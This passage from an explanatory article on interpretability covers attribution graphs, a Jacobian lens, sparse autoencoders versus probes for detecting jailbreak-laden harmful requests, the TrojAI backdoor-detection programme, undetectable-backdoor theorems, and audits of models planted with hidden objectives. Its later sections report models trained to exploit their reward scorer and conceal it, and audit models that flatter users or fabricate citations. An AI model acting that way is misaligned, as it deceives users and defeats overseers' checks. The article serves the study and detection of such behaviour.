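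The interventions are also a fairly lenient test. The researchers usually changed many features at once and checked only the direction of the effect. They tried the change at several layers and reported the result from the layer where the effect was largest. In a more systematic test, the graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect. One layer after a change, the repaired model responded much as the original did, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

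Labelling features is difficult even for addition, where the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they relied only on text examples, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. The transcoder must also be trained, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for an open model with 9 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders build the graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations,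 including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Reading unspoken words in newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a different method and applied it to larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mostly reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It repeats the key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and some experiments use Opus 4.6.

The method, the Jacobian lens, needs no transcoder. For each layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the residual stream there would shift the stream at the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

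J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying it by J(ℓ) and applying the model's own final step, which turns the stream into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words. The current activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce the top words at some point. Averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from the way one particular prompt uses it.

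Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6.

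The researchers repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step. The swap put the expected new answer first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When they compared swaps at different depths, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept first and then computes the answer. It is also evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly.

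The lens captures only a small part of what the model represents, which the researchers call the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but on two-step questions the intermediate concept affects the answer mainly through this part. For 90 such questions, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they swapped the rest while keeping the J-space from changing, the answer changed as expected in 6% of trials.

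For other tasks, the J-space has very little effect. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, but only the answer about authors depended on it. Someone who only read the lens could easily have concluded that the model was using the word both times.

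Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position had similarly selective effects. The most severe version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working. Written steps seem to replace some of the internal ones, so the text may influence the answer even when it doesn't describe the whole computation.

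The swaps often fail. In one experiment, the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another in 16 types of question, such as the capital or the main language of France. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens's directions for them may be slightly wrong. The basic lens can only read concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

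The word "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper claims a functional similarity and takes no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the lens doesn't depend on access to Claude. The large experiments do depend on it, since Anthropic ran them on its own models.

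The lens is quick to read on a new prompt, but it yields only a list of words, and researchers must work out the steps between them. An attribution graph proposes those steps but takes hours of work. The two methods agree on one surprising result. With attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often selects a rhyme before it starts the line that will end with it. Researchers using the lens found the same in Sonnet 4.5, and when they swapped the planned word "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Two such different tools are unlikely to produce the same artefact, although the same company built both.

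### From one prompt to a whole system

A good trace with a successful intervention shows that a particular mechanism influenced a particular answer. For the Dallas prompt, we can be confident that the model represented Texas and that this representation helped determine the answer. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

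Generalising from one prompt is hard because features are often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, so someone who had studied one prompt would have found a "say during" feature that was inactive on others.

Some of the weights between features are the same for every input, so it might be possible to avoid tracing the computation prompt by prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to use these weights as a general wiring diagram, but it was hard to read because millions of features share the same residual stream, and many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. The diagram became readable when the researchers kept only the features that were active on their 10,000 addition prompts. They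 could do this because they could list every sum, which nobody can do for loan applications or intelligence reports.

Tracing a sample of prompts is slow and leaves large gaps. At three hours each, 1,000 short prompts would take 3,000 hours, and if the success rate stayed at a quarter, only about 250 would yield a useful partial explanation. Those 250 would not be representative, because the method fails more often on unusual text such as the scrambled request for malware. Attackers are likely to write that kind of text.

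A graph also normally shows only the features that were active. Haiku has "can't answer the question" features that are on by default and switch off when it recognises a familiar name. To explain why it invents an answer, researchers have to notice that these features are missing. They did so by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to know what to compare. If a model behaves badly only in response to some rare phrase, the responsible features could be inactive on every prompt an auditor traces, even if each graph is accurate.

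## Testing whether the tools find what is really there

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against one. They have to test such tools indirectly, for instance by comparing them with simpler methods on a practical task.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on a task of this kind, recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. Other people care about this task, success is easy to measure, and the researchers thought autoencoders might have an advantage.

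The competitor was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors that can be built from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products, and flags the input if the total is high enough. The autoencoder-based detectors worked the same way but could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team expected this restriction to help because a probe that can use every activation may rely on coincidental patterns in the training examples, while one that relies on a feature for "violence" should keep working when the wording changes.

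The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts designed to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They then tested the detectors on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 "shifted" prompts, which came from other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

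The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and the similar ones, and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. A detector with about 20 features could do so on both the training prompts and the similar ones, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

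Some of the relevant information was already missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.002 on similar prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. On the shifted prompts, the probe ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 with the original activations.

Smith and colleagues couldn't determine why the features did badly. The model may not build "harmful intent" out of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have failed. Or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The sparsity penalty can cause one known defect, feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two arrows at right angles, and the word "snake" activates both at strength 1. Two separate features would have a total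 activity of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between the arrows needs only √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty is smaller. The general "starts with S" feature then stays off for "snake", and a detector that relies on it misses the word.

In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals. It gave the method less priority after this experiment and other groups' negative results on related tasks. Smith and colleagues speculate that the field has over-invested in autoencoders, and they are similarly pessimistic about transcoders, which are used to build Anthropic's attribution graphs. But they don't consider either method useless, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from any one task.

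### Where autoencoders helped

The autoencoder was also useful in the same project, because it helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by detecting question marks instead of harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods, and the linear probe then beat the autoencoder on the cleaned data.

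The two tasks differ in what the investigator knows beforehand. Training a linear probe requires naming a concept and collecting labelled examples of it, and nobody had thought to collect examples of question marks. An autoencoder learns features without labels, so it can find a pattern nobody was looking for.

Even this advantage may be small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect spurious patterns and poor-quality data, such as reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe. Autoencoders performed better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other detectors didn't consistently improve the results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

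*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists successes by other groups. With few labelled examples, researchers have used autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each study examined a single case, and the baselines varied in rigour. A regular expression is a much simpler concept than harmful intent, so an autoencoder is more likely to have a clean feature for it. An organisation that knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples should therefore try a linear probe first.

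### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers had tested heat maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the maps changed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models.

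They graded the features with a popular automated test. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model then reads passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the feature. A high score means the description is good at predicting when the feature is active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. This suggests that the randomised models did so well because they still convert a word such as "Texas" into the same numbers each time. An autoencoder can then find a "Texas" feature and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the feature comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

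The score did not capture a difference between the trained and randomised models. In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Earlier research on chess games also found that autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient.

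Averaging can inflate the scores further. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose 99 features have clear descriptions but are each active on only one token in 10,000, while one feature that nobody can interpret is active on half of all tokens. By the usual average, 99% of the features are interpretable, but a random activation from real text has only about a 2% chance of belonging to one of them. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

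### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan has so many measurements that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers often make comparable mistakes, and proposes a test for them. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised versions of it, and calculates

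p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means a randomised network would rarely give such a good result. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get below the customary threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the real one, and the test doesn't require retraining the model.

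The paper applies the test to linear probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised versions. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the numbers that represent each word at the start, and it remains after those numbers pass through random layers.

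The test partly supported other researchers' finding that language models represent where places are in the world. In a small Pythia model, a probe could already explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the initial word representations. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers, the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be chance. The later layers therefore add geographical structure, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

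One objection is that better methods will eventually make these tests unnecessary. But according to the paper, many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers introduced one case at a time. A more serious limitation is that a network can pass the test without using the information that the probe found. To show that the network uses this information, researchers still need to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

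### One network, two explanations

Interventions have a weakness of their own, which the paper illustrates with a simple logic function. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. This is like a smoke detector connected to a bell by two separate wires.

A circuit here is a part of a network that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers commonly test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The last two columns of this table show what each circuit predicts if someone also forces one of the units to 1 while the input is 0.

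| Circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, "A only" and "B only" both match the full network perfectly. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because the evidence fits more than one answer. More data of the same kind won't help, and preferring the smallest circuit won't either, since A and B are interchangeable.

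Forcing each unit to 1 does settle the question, because only the full network gives the right output in both cases. But we knew which interventions to try because we could see the wiring. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

This ambiguity matters most when someone wants to change a system. An engineer who thinks that A alone carries the signal might disable A to silence the bell, but the bell would still ring. If the engineer instead disables one unit at a time to see which ones matter, the bell rings each time, so both units appear irrelevant.

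In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks and found examples of this ambiguity in the form of rival circuits and algorithms. Even a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network equally well. Many incompatible circuits remained after they kept only the smallest faithful ones, and the searches also produced explanations for random networks.

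Large models are harder to search exhaustively, but the same problem appears there. Different analyses can produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is only to predict what the network does on ordinary inputs, any circuit that fits its behavior is enough. Someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses should either give evidence against the alternatives or report all the circuits that fit.

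### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible circuits, so nobody can try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of the search are intractable for multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered type of network used for ACAS Xu. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve these problems quickly for every such network. Many of them stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer would be enough.

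Some less ambitious searches are easy, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but contains at least one unit that it can't do without. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and we want a circuit that preserves its output for one particular input. We list the units in any order and imagine switching them off one after another. The output starts out right and is wrong once every unit is off, so at some point switching off one more unit must break it. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten runs of the network. The units still on just before that point form the circuit, but it may include hundreds that aren't needed.

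The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, but the best tools solve every standard ACAS Xu case in under two minutes. Adolfi and colleagues' theorems also don't directly cover transformers, because transformers have attention layers.

Practical methods for language models avoid searching every possible circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which estimates the connections between parts of a model. The computation required grows with the number of pairs of locations the researchers include. With 100 locations, there are 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ possible circuits. This is consistent with the theorems, because a fast method doesn't have to find the smallest circuit in every case.

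A verification tool should finish with either a proof or a counterexample, but a fast circuit-finding method may return a circuit without any evidence that a smaller or very different one wouldn't work just as well. Researchers are now trying to supply such evidence. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, covers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### What remains unsolved

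Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Their survey suggests that the first step is the most basic difficulty. Researchers still lack a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, the kind of part they look for. The features they find also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder that finds them. For example, autoencoders trained on chat conversations have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general text usually don't. If features were the network's own units of computation, they should not depend on the investigator's choice of text.

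Researchers can predict much of an autoencoder's reconstruction error from the original activations, so the parts it misses aren't just noise. Even a perfect autoencoder would only describe the activations, without explaining how the weights produce them.

Larger autoencoders make smaller errors but need more compute. An autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a full decomposition needs one for every layer. Nobody knows whether the compute required grows faster or more slowly than the compute required for the model itself. Increasing an autoencoder's size also helps only up to a point, because one with a separate feature for every piece of data would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

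Testing the descriptions is hard because researchers rarely know the right answer. They can get around this by creating artificial data from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Real language models may be easier or harder than artificial data, so the figure can't be applied to them directly, but it shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features even under controlled conditions. Researchers can also train a model with a hidden behaviour and see whether investigators can find it.

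Sharkey and colleagues also discuss training networks to be easier to take apart, for example by allowing only a few units to be active at once. Many of these attempts have produced less capable models, and concepts have often ended up sharing units anyway.

### Full understanding, useful tools or automated research

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these problems. Some still want to reverse engineer networks completely. The best argument for this is that a partial account may leave out the behaviour that matters. An auditor who needs to rule out every hidden behaviour can't rely on a tool that has only been shown to find known ones.

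Smith and colleagues favour a more pragmatic approach. They doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find, and they think an approximate understanding may be enough to debug a strange failure or detect a model deceiving its users. They want researchers to judge tools by whether they beat strong baselines on such tasks. This test would have exposed the weakness of autoencoders sooner. But a tool's score on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on others, as Smith and colleagues admit, and a useful result can still have the wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view of explanations, but it argues that benchmarks of usefulness need null tests.

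Research from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. Anthropic's Jacobian lens doesn't use autoencoders, and swapping the concepts it reveals often changes a model's answer as predicted. Pragmatists can cite this as evidence that a partial tool is useful, but people who want full understanding can object that the lens captures at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

A third possibility is that AI systems will do most of the interpretability work. Language models already write the descriptions of an autoencoder's features, since there are often tens of thousands of them, too many to label by hand. Sharkey and colleagues list automating further steps among the field's open problems. If an AI system could trace a prompt without hours of human effort, researchers could study many more prompts. They could also try the many interventions needed to find a backup pathway that produces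 the same output when the first is disabled. A network with 300 units has 44,850 pairs, too many for a person to test but few enough for a computer.

However, cheaper labour would not supply the missing ground truth. An automated researcher needs a measure of success, and Heap and colleagues showed that randomised networks can score about as well as trained ones on a widely used measure. An AI system that tried only to raise that score could produce millions of accurate descriptions without explaining anything the model had learned. Its developers would also have to test it on randomised networks and reward it for ruling out rival circuits.

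## Searching models for planted behaviour

Researchers can supply the missing ground truth by planting a behaviour in a model. They give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, or whether there is one, and count how often the investigators get it right using the tool being tested. A tool that passes may still miss problems that arise naturally, but there is little reason to trust it anywhere else if it fails this test.

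The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, or trojan. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a small sticker on a road sign, and then produces the output the attacker chose. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they almost never include the trigger. Backdoors are a risk for any organisation that uses a model someone else trained.

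### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme on backdoors, in February 2019 and began it in 2020. The programme's first aim was to tell whether someone had tampered with a finished model, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). TrojAI assumed a buyer who has the model but knows little or nothing about its training. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors.

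The research teams competed in rounds. For each round, the evaluators, led by NIST, assembled a set of models, some clean and some with backdoors. They published part of the set with the answers, so that teams could develop detectors, and kept two other parts secret. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours to be tested on the first secret part. The evaluators used the second secret part to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the first through repeated submissions.

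The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered text classifiers, object detectors, simulated agents that navigate a small world, malware detectors and, in April 2024, language models. The evaluators also made the task harder by releasing fewer example models, in some rounds only one clean and one with a backdoor.

At first, the evaluators scored each detector's probabilities using cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At 99.9% it is 6.9, although the verdict is the same and equally wrong. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme switched to the ranking score that Google DeepMind used in its experiment with harmful requests. Guessing gets 0.5 on this score and a perfect detector gets 1.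 It was a fairer measure of the detectors, but a buyer with only one model to judge needs a probability more than a ranking.

### Weight analysis and trigger search

The teams settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. One team examined the final layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the classifier label any image a stop sign, the classifier has to assign a much wider range of internal features to that class than to the others, so the weights in that class's row tend to add up to an unusually large number.

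The team used Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between an outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range of values. If the rows for five classes add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.2, the result is (5.2 − 2.2) / (5.2 − 1.9), or about 0.91. A result closer to 1 makes the outlying class more suspicious.

Other teams computed many such statistics and trained an ordinary classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector of this type that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger.

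A network's hidden units can be in any order, so a detector that compares weights position by position could mistake a harmless reordering for tampering. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the counting network from the alarm example, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the alarm's behaviour. Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem. In one set of networks with random starting weights, sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one group of networks that developers had adapted from pre-trained models, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting discards information about where each weight was.

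The second approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's outputs, looking for a change to the input that pushes many different examples towards the same output. Suppose the software has to alter about 200 pixels to make the model classify most photographs as a dog, a cat or a bird, but only nine to make it classify them all as a truck. Those nine pixels are probably a trigger, or close to one. Trigger inversion takes far more computation per model than weight analysis, but it gives the buyer a possible trigger to inspect and test, rather than only a degree of suspicion.

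Trigger inversion is much harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible triggers of ten tokens. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts therefore searched for the planted response instead. If a model has been trained to produce one fixed sentence, each token of that sentence makes the next one much more likely, even without the trigger. The software can therefore try each of the 32,000 tokens as the first one and check whether one continuation becomes very likely.

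### How well the detectors did

The table shows scores from some of the rounds. The weight-analysis scores come from one team's method, and the trigger-search scores are the best that Reese and colleagues list for that approach.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Detectors of malicious PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
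| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.95 | – |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Two teams using trigger search got a perfect score on language models. Yet the same report concludes that large language models are an unsolved security problem and that new attacks are so subtle that they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The round's conditions explain most of this contradiction. Every backdoor linked a fixed piece of text to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. The backdoored models were also small by current standards, as the programme evaluated none with more than about seven billion parameters. In other backdoors,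 the trigger can be an abstract topic and the planted behaviour a general willingness to break rules, which leaves no fixed sentence to search for.

The evaluators relaxed just one of these conditions by running the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. Weaker backdoors mattered less in older question-answering models, where they lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

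Detectors also tended to work only on the kind of model their designers had prepared for. In early rounds, several that did well on one set of image classifiers did badly on the next set. Later the evaluators found that many detectors still worked when the architecture changed but were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Network size also mattered, because a large network with an easy task has much spare capacity, and a backdoor can hide in many tiny changes to the weights.

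The evaluators also applied two interpretability tools to models whose triggers they knew. In one model, the word "playfully" activated the backdoor. Sparse autoencoders trained on this model had recognisable features for ideas such as quantity and relative time, but the evaluators couldn't identify one for the backdoor. In several layers, texts with the trigger activated different features from texts without it, but so did texts with a harmless control word instead.

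Linear probes did much better. On language models like those in the 2024 round, a probe at the best layer could usually detect when an input had activated a backdoor, with a median score of 0.993. But the evaluators had trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples, so can't build the probe. Probes had the same advantage in Google DeepMind's experiment.

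### When most alarms are false

Some of the detectors' alarms came from models that nobody had tampered with. A classifier may learn from its training photographs that cows stand on grass, and a patch of grass then works rather like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans. An attacker could exploit them, so an alarm about one has some value, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

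False alarms matter most when real backdoors are rare. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 models and 1% of them have a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8%. If half of the models had backdoors, as in several of the report's test sets, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector that does well in a competition can therefore be wrong in more than nine out of ten alarms where backdoors are rare, even if its error rates stay the same.

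If 1% of models are affected, the detector could flag only about one clean model in 1,000 for nine out of ten alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low would take thousands of clean models. The published training sets for which Reese and colleagues give figures contained between 120 and 288 models, clean and backdoored together, so even a perfect score on a set of that size would not establish that the false alarm rate is low enough.

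The agency can investigate its alarms, for example by trying out a trigger the software has reconstructed. This will remove some false alarms, but a natural trojan may pass the check because its trigger works. The 8,920 cleared models look safer, since only about 0.1% of them have a backdoor. That figure assumes that the detector catches 90% of the backdoors real attackers plant, but the programme could measure the detection rate only on backdoors it had planted itself.

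### What cryptography rules out

Better detectors would reduce both kinds of error, but no practical detector can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's test cases, but the company can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

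Their first result concerns an examiner who can run the model as often as they like but can't look inside. A dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient method will find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. If they do, the bank can't rule out a backdoor by testing, however many cases it tries.

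The second result covers an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to two learning methods, one of which trains networks with a single hidden layer. For these methods, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one meaningfully better than by guessing. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are hard to solve. One concerns high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points, and the other is finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

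An "efficient" algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. The theorem does not apply to an examiner with unlimited time, so it doesn't conflict with the proofs about ACAS Xu, whose networks are small enough for tools to search completely. For larger networks, a complete search could take impossibly long. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying that small changes to an input can't alter the output. If a training method allows such a backdoor, it can produce a model that looks just as robust as an honestly trained one, although a small change to any input would change its output.

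The theorem describes what a skilled and dishonest trainer could do, but most backdoors may be much easier to find. The second result has not been proved for the transformers behind language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an attacker who only corrupts the training data would usually leave detectable traces, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests the same. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for models from an untrusted source, but it does not predict how often a detector will succeed in practice.

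A buyer might be able to protect against a backdoor without finding it. If the training method is standard, the trainer could prove that they followed it, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can plant a backdoor. The buyer could instead add random noise to each input, which may disrupt a small trigger. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the trigger is, and too much noise makes the model useless. Further training may not help, because some backdoors survive it.

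Reese and colleagues cite this theorem as one reason TrojAI turned to removing backdoors. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's accuracy it preserved. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 60% to 54%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard shown in the report scored 0.52. The report concludes that complete removal is still unsolved and that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

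### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Unlike a backdoor, which does nothing until its trigger appears, a hidden objective can influence many of a model's ordinary answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

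Three of the four teams found the planted behaviour. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its behaviour. The result is good evidence that access matters but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the three teams could also read the data, and testing a single model isn't enough to establish which tools an auditor needs.

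An experiment of this kind is also hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, replaced the human teams with an automated auditor and the single model with 56. They made each model by planting one of 14 behaviours in a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flatters its users, another favours Russian interests when it discusses policy, and another makes up citations about AI safety.

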